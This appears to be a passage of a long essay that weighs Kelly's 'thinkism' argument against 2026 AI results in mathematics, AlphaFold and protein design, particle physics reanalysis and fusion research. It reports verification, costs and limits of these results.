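The next Erdős result was much harder to dismiss. The unit-distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture with an infinite family of arrangements, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, OpenAI's head of mathematics work, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

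According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said in July that he had solved the Jacobian conjecture using Claude, his company's model. The conjecture concerns when other polynomials can undo a transformation given by polynomials. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

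On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the claims four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions in 63% of the families and special cases in another 27%, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The table gives these percentages as approximate counts.

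| | Number | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Result families released | 372 | 9% |
| Full solutions claimed | about 234 | 6% |
| Families with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

The best-known result in the release concerns the Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859. A formula called the zeta function equals zero at certain points, and those points determine how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from its predicted value. Riemann conjectured that these zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model proved a weaker version, that none has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the predicted count of primes to roughly *x* to the power 7/8, compared with roughly the square root of *x* under the full hypothesis. For primes below 10²⁴, the maximum error is about 10²¹ instead of 10¹².

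Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, one of the number theorists who worked through the proof, told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called this one "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas." This fits Anissimov's argument that people can have all the pieces of a discovery without putting them together.

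### What is confirmed about Navier–Stokes and Riemann

Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of liquids and gases, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which OpenAI published on 8 September along with a Lean proof, claims that this can happen.

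In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The machine-checked proof is therefore probably a solution, but it does not confirm the paper's argument. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, with no outside force on the fluid. They had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) covered the result.

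The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis is much stronger. Alpöge released his and Claude's proof on the same day, as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption. His checks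 also covered the generalised hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, though not the broader versions.

The proof could be wrong only if all those programs shared an undetected fault, but it still lacks an explanation. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one expert said that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Alpöge admits that he does not yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The institute's rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

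A person may also have solved the problem by thought. Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete draft proof on the same day as Alpöge, after nearly 12 years of work without AI. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, considers it credible, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

### The slow steps that remain

Mathematics needs no laboratory, but AI systems still need computing power to do it. OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time, at a reported cost of millions of dollars. The October results cost far less. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. That average covers only the results OpenAI released. If failed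 attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each released result took about eleven times that amount once the failures are counted.

OpenAI released no results for more than 3,600 of the problems and has not said which ones. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the list would help people judge what the model cannot do. It would not show what AI can never do, though. In August, three months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had made progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis, and Anthropic said it did not expect those methods to lead to a proof.

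Checking is still slow wherever nobody has written the proof in Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. Leech and colleagues say such repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. They also found that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements in the release matched the original problems. More than half of the families had no complete Lean proof, and an expert can need weeks to referee a long paper. This delay should shrink as models formalise more of their own work, since seventeen million lines took a day to certify.

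Human understanding is harder to speed up. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that treating open problems as a benchmark could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, found 16 problems he had worked on for years among the October results and wept, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. James Maynard of Oxford was excited by the Riemann proof but called it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

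This slows mathematics down if the aim is for people to know why primes behave as they do, because a proof nobody can follow achieves only part of that aim, and people read no faster than before. The lack of understanding may hardly matter if the aim is more theorems. A later Lean proof can build on a certified theorem without anyone understanding it, and four other papers in the October release already cite the weaker Riemann result.

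People also still choose the problems. OpenAI's model worked on questions that others had thought worth asking, some of them for decades. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who advises OpenAI on its releases, says a problem's real importance lies in the new lines of research it opens and what its proof reveals about other problems. The 2026 results show that AI can answer famous questions, but they are much weaker evidence that it can come up with important new ones.

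Consent hardly matters by comparison. The Clay Institute can withhold its money, and an association for human mathematics has urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI, but a certified theorem would still be true.

### What this proves about thinkism

Kelly wrote that an intelligence that runs no experiments can have thoughts but not results. This is false as a general rule, because in mathematics a thought that passes checking is a result. Kelly's examples come from biology and physics, and mathematics doesn't refute those. But it does show that a shortage of thinking can hold a field back for decades. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four known fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told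 Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

Mathematics also gives a rough estimate of how much remains to be found in what people already know, a question that Anissimov's historical examples left open. The October run produced something worth releasing on about one problem in eleven, at a few hours of computing per success. That fraction can't be applied to biology, where the missing piece may be a measurement rather than an argument.

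AI's skill at mathematics may not transfer to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Even if the skill transferred perfectly, a model asked which of 4,000 compounds slow ageing in mice could not deduce the answer from axioms. It could rank the compounds so that fewer needed testing, but the tests would still have to be run on mice, which live for two or three years.

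Even theorems about physics concern the equations, not the things they describe. Water consists of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed, so if the Navier–Stokes equations allow it, they must stop describing water before then. To find out where, someone would have to measure water or rely on earlier measurements of how molecules behave. Witten likewise doubts that the Yang–Mills proof will change how physicists work, since experiments had already confirmed the theory's predictions very accurately. The October release also included a faster way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up much of the world's computing, but thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice.

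## Predicting protein structures: thought applied to fifty years of measurements

Protein folding was the first scientific problem that the AI in Kelly's 2008 scenario had to solve. Twelve years later, AlphaFold 2, a far narrower AI from Google DeepMind, largely solved it for natural proteins. It can usually predict a protein's shape about as accurately as a laboratory can measure it, without running experiments. But it learned from shapes that biologists had already measured, so both sides of the thinkism dispute can cite it as support.

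### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about twenty kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Myoglobin, for example, which stores oxygen in muscle, has a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule. The shape of the pocket lets the iron pick up oxygen and later release it, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains.

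Biologists can read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, from DNA. Finding its shape takes much longer. The usual method is to purify the protein, get it to form crystals, and work out where the atoms are from how the crystals scatter X-rays. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, write that one structure takes months to years of work. Laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

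As Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool recount in *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), the biochemist Christian Anfinsen held that each protein sequence adopts one specific structure. If so, a good enough thinker could in principle deduce a protein's shape from its sequence and the laws of physics. In practice, simulations struggled even with medium-sized proteins, because they needed too much computing and their physics was not accurate enough. Trying every shape is also hopeless, because a chain of 100 amino acids with only three possible positions for each would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes.

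### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 uses evidence from evolution as well as physics. It searches databases for related protein sequences, many from other species, and lines them up so that each column shows the amino acids found at one position. Some columns tend to change together. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit, and a mutation in the other can restore it. Positions that change together are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

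The program keeps one table of the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions. A neural network uses each table to update the other over 48 rounds. The updates to the second table work on three positions at a time, because the distances between them must be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 apart. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) Another part of the network turns the tables into coordinates for the atoms, and the program feeds the result back in to refine it. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

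The network learned to do this by predicting structures that laboratories had already measured, comparing its predictions with the measurements, and adjusting itself. It went through about ten million examples in the first week of training, or roughly sixteen a second, so many structures came up repeatedly. In mathematics, a computer can check an attempt using the rules alone because they determine the answer, but here the checking relied on stored measurements. Measuring a structure might have taken somebody a year, but the network could then check a prediction against the result almost instantly.

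The public test was CASP, a contest that has run every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has yet published, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly until 2016, then jumped in 2018 and again in 2020. That year, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8 ångströms.

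### Who measured the structures

In the 1960s, crystallographers shared their results by posting boxes of punched cards or magnetic tape. *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* describes how Walter Hamilton, a chemist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, offered after a 1971 meeting to host a common archive. The Protein Data Bank opened that year with seven structures, and by 2025 it had more than 230,000.

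In 2017, *RCSB Protein Data Bank* estimated that replacing the archive's contents would cost more than $13 billion. The article was arguing for the archive's value, but the estimate is believable. The archive held about 130,000 structures at the time, so the estimate works out to about $100,000 per structure, for work that could take a laboratory months.

Some scientists used to release their structures only on request, and some not at all, according to *Structural biology data archiving*. Structural biologists campaigned to make depositing structures a condition of publication, and journals and funders enforced it. Since February 2008, crystallographers have also had to deposit the X-ray measurements behind each new structure, which lets others check and improve it. Storing a structure permanently costs about 1% as much as determining it, so the main obstacle to sharing was getting competitors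 to agree.

In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) use this history to argue that social arrangements often limit AI in science more than technology does. They complain that universities reward new models more than datasets, although most models are soon out of date and a good dataset can last for decades. They also say that without CASP's two decades of work, it would have been hard to show meaningful progress even with sophisticated networks.

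Their claim about the archive is well supported, since AlphaFold 2 could not have learned from structures that laboratories kept private. Their case for CASP is weaker, because anyone with a dated archive can test a program on structures released after its training data ended, as Jumper and colleagues also did with 10,795 protein chains. CASP made the result hard to dispute and kept people working on the problem, but it probably wasn't indispensable. The archive and the contest had both existed for more than twenty years before 2018, so shared data did not solve the problem on its own.

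### Who was right

Protein folding supports Anissimov's point about overlooked discoveries better than most of his own examples do. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. The team then used AlphaFold to predict structures for nearly all human proteins. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions. At $100,000 each, measuring that many structures would cost $26 trillion. A prediction is worth less than a measurement, and nobody would have paid to measure most of these proteins, but the existing data clearly held far more information than people had extracted from them.

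The folding step in the 2008 scenario therefore looks more plausible than it did. The archive already held tens of thousands of structures in 2008, and nobody knows how few of them a better learner would have needed.

Kelly was right that the data had to come first. On The Technium he called thinking "only part of science; maybe even a small part", and for proteins that is true at least of the cost. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* gives DeepMind's total expenses as £595 million, of which AlphaFold accounted for only a fraction. AlphaFold 2 is also substantially less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences.

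Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, tested more directly how far AI gets without the data. Twelve general-purpose coding agents predicted structures from CASP's 2024 round without specialised neural networks. The best agent averaged 56.9 points out of 100 when it could use databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 (2024) on proteins that resembled a known structure, but scored less than half as well as it did on proteins that didn't. The agents worked under time limits, so they might do better with more time. The models had also presumably learned a good deal of biology in training, so even the 24.1 doesn't measure thought alone.

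General models are getting better at predicting protein structures. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* reports OpenAI's average results on a scale from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, GPT-6.2 scored 0.26 and an unreleased model scored 0.38, while ESMFold2, a specialised program, scored 0.93. But a general language model can also score high after training on structures. *RumiFold* (2026) reports 0.840 for one such model, on a different set of proteins. For now, measured structures seem to add much more than general intelligence does, though the gap may narrow.

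### New proteins

The 2008 scenario needed artificial proteins. Designing them reverses the prediction problem, because the designer starts with a shape and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 had designed shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five medical targets. A specialised model supplied the sequences, and other models helped choose which candidates to make. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 candidates (11%) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

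Anthropic had reported a higher rate in August. Its Claude models ran specialised design tools, and 354 of the 1,320 designs (27%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. The targets and methods differed, so the two rates do not show which company's models design better. Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* adds that all 90 designs for one target failed, and that there was little indication of this in the computer scores.

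These rates are impressive for proteins that never existed before, but a device made of several such parts works only if every part does. A device with ten parts, each with an independent 27% chance of working, would have about one chance in 500,000 of working at the first attempt. A designer could order many versions of each part and keep the ones that bind, but somebody would have to test them first.

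### What a predicted shape leaves out

AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which often shows a protein held still in a crystal, but many proteins change shape as they work. In 2020 John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. Six years later he told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that a "whole string" of related problems remained, including how proteins move between shapes and how other molecules bind to them.

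Most proteins also work in groups, and much of the recent progress has been in predicting the structures of these complexes. The AlphaFold database gained almost two million predicted complexes in 2026, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*. ESMFold2's developers say it beats AlphaFold 3 on complexes, and have used it to build an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, who helped develop AlphaFold's sequence search, told Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, that his main question was how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones. The previous version had done poorly on those.

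Even a correctly predicted complex doesn't show how a living cell will respond when a drug blocks one of its parts. The OpenAI and Anthropic experiments didn't test this, since both measured binding outside the body. Finding out whether a patient gets better also takes clinical trials.

There is less evidence about how much AlphaFold has sped up research. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* reports more than two million users of the database in 190 countries, which shows that people find it useful but not how much time it saves them. Kovalevskiy and his co-authors, who all work at Google DeepMind, describe wide adoption and say that predictions have sped up the measurement of structures. Crystallographers can use a prediction as a first guess when they interpret their X-ray data, so AlphaFold shortens some of the experiments it depends on.

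The effect on a whole project is probably smaller. If finding a structure took one year of a five-year project, an instant prediction would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. The larger benefit may come from projects that nobody would have started without a structure, and those are hard to count.

### Which other fields have such a store

Channing and Ghosh say AI works best in fields with systematically collected data, a clear measure of success, known sources of uncertainty, repeatable experiments and good simulations. Protein scientists had most of these. They also had related protein sequences, which evolution had produced through what was in effect a very long series of natural experiments, in which harmful mutations mostly died out.

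Genetics has a comparable store of data, with 2.6 billion sequences in the public database GenBank. Materials science has the Materials Project, which lists properties of more than 154,000 materials. But those properties come from calculations, so a model trained on them also learns their errors.

Cancer research has much less data to work with. A typical genetic study might cover 10,000 genes in only 100 patients, so many patterns fit the data by chance. Researchers spent 329.5 hours over six months trying to combine nine files from a public archive of cancer images, and found only 41 data fields that appeared in three or more of the files. Better AI could probably do most of that work, since it consists of reading and programming, but it could not supply data from more patients.

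Drug companies privately hold many more structures of proteins attached to drug-like molecules than the public Protein Data Bank does. One participant in a project on drug binding estimated that the bank has only about 10,000. In 2026 five companies let researchers train OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 confidential structures without the structures leaving the companies' computers. Inc. Russia reports that the model then made highly accurate predictions in more than half of 1,056 test cases, up from about a third. Outsiders have not been able to test the model, but the gain suggests that an agreement between companies may be the quickest way to better predictions in this area.

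Ageing, Kelly's main example, is harder. Researchers can compare people of different ages today, but collecting an archive of tissue data from the same people as they age would take a lifetime.

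## Particle physics and fusion: when the instrument must be built first

AlphaFold could learn from measurements that biologists had been storing for fifty years, but physicists often need a measurement that no existing machine can make. Kelly's most emphatic example is the collider, which smashes particles together at high energy so that physicists can study what comes out. Without one, he wrote on The Technium, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's "will know nothing new." Some cases in the history of physics fit his claim, but at least one famous case doesn't.

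### One anomaly and two predictions

| | First known or predicted | Explained or detected | Years between | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's extra motion | 1859 | 1915 | 56 | A theory |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 | A powerful enough collider |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 99 | A sensitive enough detector |

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that it turns slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. By later measurements the excess is 43 arcseconds a century, which would take about three million years to add up to one full turn. Astronomers searched for an unknown planet whose pull might explain the excess and found none. In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated the orbit from his new theory of general relativity and got the missing 43 arcseconds. He needed no new observation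 of Mercury, so a better thinker might have found the answer sooner.

Agreement with Mercury's orbit was not enough to confirm general relativity. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall had pointed out that Newton's law would also fit the orbit if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. The Moon's motion later ruled that out. General relativity also predicted that the Sun bends starlight twice as much as Newtonian theory does, and astronomers had to wait for a total eclipse in 1919 to check this.

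The Higgs boson is the particle associated with a field that gives other elementary particles their mass. Peter Higgs and others proposed the field in 1964, but nobody could have calculated the boson's mass from their theory alone. By 2012 physicists had used data from earlier colliders to narrow it to roughly 120 to 160 times the mass of a proton, and it turned out to be 133 times.

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that Einstein predicted in 1916. When the American LIGO detectors first registered one in 2015, it changed the length of their four-kilometre arms by a few thousandths of the width of a proton. By then, few physicists doubted that the waves existed, because a pair of stars discovered in 1974 had been spiralling together at the predicted rate. But the signal came from two merging black holes, each about 30 times as heavy as the Sun, and astronomers had not known that such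 heavy pairs existed. General relativity allows such pairs but does not determine how common they are.

The economics blog Noahpinion argues that AI will nearly eliminate the delay between data and theory. Its examples suggest that this delay is often short. Max Planck took a couple of years to explain the measured spectrum of radiation from hot objects, and Watson and Crick worked out the shape of DNA about a year after the data they needed became available. Saving a year or two per discovery would be a useful but modest gain. The gain would be much larger in a field that is stuck, as astronomy was on Mercury's orbit.

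### Where the Large Hadron Collider's years went

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), where physicists found the Higgs boson, is a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Just over 28 years passed between the symposium that started the project and the announcement of the discovery.

| Period | Main work | Years |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984 to December 1994 | Design, prototype magnets, persuading governments | 10.8 |
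| December 1994 to April 1998 | Finance, detailed design, more prototypes | 3.3 |
| April 1998 to September 2008 | Digging, manufacture, installation | 10.4 |
| September 2008 to November 2009 | Repair | 1.2 |
| November 2009 to July 2012 | Collisions and analysis | 2.6 |

The first decade involved building and persuasion as well as thinking. CERN built increasingly elaborate prototypes of superconducting magnets that work at −271.3°C, with a successful test at 8.73 tesla in 1994 (Nellist, 2024, *LEP to the LHC*). It also had to win over the governments that fund it, which was harder than winning over physicists, according to CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider*. The governments approved the project at the end of 1994, but with severe conditions. Member states would not adjust their contributions for inflation for three years (Europhysics News, 1995). The project also lost its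 financial reserve, and its leader, Lyn Evans, considered a crisis inevitable after that. The crisis came in 2001, when the cost estimate rose by 18%.

American physicists fared worse. Congress cancelled their larger Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it.

Excavation for the LHC took five years, according to CERN's *LHC Milestones*. At one site, archaeologists first dug up Gallo-Roman remains. An older machine, the Large Electron–Positron collider, occupied the main tunnel until 2000. Nine days after the first beam went round in September 2008, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets failed, and escaping helium damaged dozens of others.

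Better thinking could have shortened some of this. A cheaper design might have made the funding talks easier, and a cleverer inspection might have caught the faulty connection. Even if better thinking had eliminated the repair and everything before the 1994 approval, the project would still have taken 16.3 years, a speed-up of 1.7 times. That very generous estimate is too high, because somebody had to build and cool the prototypes, and LEP was still in the tunnel. Faster analysis would not have saved much of the last 2.6 years either, because only about one collision in several billion produces a Higgs boson, and physicists had to wait for enough of them.

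### New results from old collisions

LEP closed in 2000, but its data survive, and AI agents have begun to analyse them. Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI*, used two coding agents, Claude and Codex, to remeasure thrust in about 1.3 million collisions recorded in 1994. Thrust describes how closely the outgoing particles keep to a single line. The agents wrote all the code, while physicists directed them, checked each stage and compared the outcome with a result published in 2004. This was mainly a test of the method, since the agents had the earlier paper and the experiment's internal notes.

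Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, gave their agents more freedom. The agents received a short description of the goal, planned the analysis, wrote the code and reviewed one another's work. They first ran the analysis on a tenth of the decisive data, and a physicist had to approve the method before they could see the rest. This is a common precaution against adjusting a method until it gives the expected answer. The agents reproduced known results and also made what Moreno and colleagues believe is the first measurement of the Lund plane in LEP data. The Lund plane is a map of the radiation inside a spray of particles, arranged by angle and momentum.

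A new measurement from a collider that closed 26 years ago is a small counterexample to "nothing new". Moreno and colleagues say that experts must check such work before it counts as science, and they cite a benchmark on which no agent reliably beat a baseline that included a physicist. Their own demonstrations were single runs, which don't show how often the agents fail.

The old data might hold a more important anomaly, in the strength of the strong force, which binds quarks together. Physicists can estimate this strength in several ways. Badea and colleagues cite recent estimates from thrust of 0.1136 ± 0.0012, against a world average of 0.1180 ± 0.0009. If the two uncertainties are independent, the gap is almost three times their combined size. The cause may be an error in the calculations, which better thinking could find without another collider. This is the closest example in this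 section to Mercury's orbit, an anomaly in existing data, though it may turn out to be much less profound.

Old data are useful only if someone also kept the notes needed to interpret them. DeBardeleben expects historical records to gain value as machine reasoning gets cheaper, especially when they include calibration histories. The LEP agents relied on such notes to determine what the detector had recorded.

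### Cheaper instruments and better choices

AI can also help to design the next instrument. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), the clearest example, describes a search through unfamiliar arrangements of detector parts. The search found more than 50 designs that outperform the planned next generation under realistic constraints. In *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026) used one learning method to choose the length and orientation of two hypothetical detectors and another to tune their internal parts. They expect this approach to reduce costs. Both results come from simulations, so the savings remain estimates until someone builds a detector.

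A better design could still save more time than faster construction if it meant a smaller machine was enough. Some discoveries need no collider. Physicists found the positron in 1932 and the muon in 1936 by observing cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. But physicists can't choose a cosmic ray's energy, and very energetic ones are rare.

Choosing experiments well matters most when machine time is short. JT-60SA in Japan, the largest operating tokamak (a doughnut-shaped fusion machine), is due to begin a six-month campaign around the end of 2026. OKDIARIO's *The world’s largest operating tokamak, JT-60SA, has begun integrated commissioning* reports more than 150 proposals for it. An equal split would give each about a day. Better selection could make those days more productive, but no choice of experiment could have produced data during the machine's recent shutdown for upgrades,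 which lasted about two years.

### What fusion theory leaves open

Fusion reactors would join light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), and use the energy released. Physicists have known since the 1950s roughly what this takes. The fuel must reach more than 100 million degrees, and it must be dense enough and keep its heat long enough for the reactions to replace the heat that escapes. Anyone with the measured reaction rates can calculate these minimum conditions.

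It is much harder to calculate how long the fuel will keep its heat. At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which a tokamak holds in place with magnetic fields. Heat escapes through turbulence in the plasma. In 1982 researchers at the ASDEX tokamak in Germany found that a strongly heated plasma could suddenly start keeping its heat about twice as well. Theorists had not predicted this effect, but the design of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, relies on it.

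Simulations have also been too optimistic. The National Ignition Facility in California compresses fuel with lasers instead of holding it with magnets. Its researchers had hoped, based on computer models, to reach ignition by 2012. They were the first in the world to reach it, in 2022, according to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*.

ITER's main purpose is to study a plasma that largely heats itself. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of external heating. About a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma, so self-heating would supply 100 megawatts, twice as much as the external heaters. In the 1997 record run of JET, a European tokamak in England, self-heating came to less than a seventh of the external heating. A good theory may predict how the plasma will behave in ITER, but physicists will need the machine to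 test the theory.

### ITER's schedule

Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* traces the project to a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. ITER's managers now plan to start research in 2034, reach full plasma current in 2036 and use deuterium–tritium fuel from 2039. The previous plan scheduled a first plasma for 2025, but the nine years between that date and 2034 overstate the delay because the two milestones differ. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* explains that the first plasma would have been a brief test at 100 kiloamperes, whereas the 2034 start involves a more complete machine designed for 15 megaamperes, 150 times as much. The start of deuterium–tritium operation has slipped by four years, from 2035 to 2039.

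Some of ITER's delay came from manufacturing mistakes. According to NEI Magazine, chlorine left over from manufacturing helped crack the cooling pipes, and engineers had to replace about 23 kilometres of them. Welding had warped sections of the steel vessel, leaving gaps and misalignments of up to two centimetres, and crews had to lift one section back out of the pit for repair. The pandemic also disrupted suppliers, and in 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly over radiation shielding. Slides by ITER's Alain Bécoulet also cite "unrealistic plans" as a cause.

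More intelligence could have helped with several of these. Metallurgists already knew that chlorine compounds can crack stainless steel, so a better reviewer might have spotted the danger, and a better planner might have set honest dates. Design work took about ten years between 1987 and 2001, with more detailed design afterwards. Removing those ten years from the 49 between 1985 and 2034 would make the project about 1.3 times as fast. The project also spent 18 months in a stalemate over the site, and years making the parts. OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026) reports that Europe's five vessel sections alone took 16 years, more than two million hours of work and 750 kilometres of welds.

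Assembly is now going better. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that crews lowered the seventh of nine modules into place in November 2026, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. The project is about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, and the last two modules should follow by mid-2027. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) quotes ITER as saying that crews have become faster and more predictable with each module. The crews improved by doing the work, and more thought at the start might not have replaced that practice.

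Researchers may answer some of the questions ITER was designed to study sooner with other machines. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is building a smaller tokamak called SPARC with stronger magnets made from newer superconductors. The European Union wants two pilot facilities running in the early 2030s, according to UA.News' *EU unveils strategy for commercial fusion power plants by 2034*. Building a smaller machine is a good way to get around a slow step, though engineers first had to develop and test the magnets.

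### AI at the controls

In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator, then adjusted the real machine's magnetic coils thousands of times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes, and once held two separate plasmas at the same time. In 2024 a Princeton-led team trained a network on records from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict an instability about 0.3 seconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it.

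The Swiss result shows that simulation can replace a lot of practice on a real machine, at least where the physics is well understood. The San Diego network needed records of earlier plasmas, much as AlphaFold needed measured proteins. A new tokamak has no records of its own, and a network trained on data from a smaller machine may not work on a plasma that mostly heats itself.

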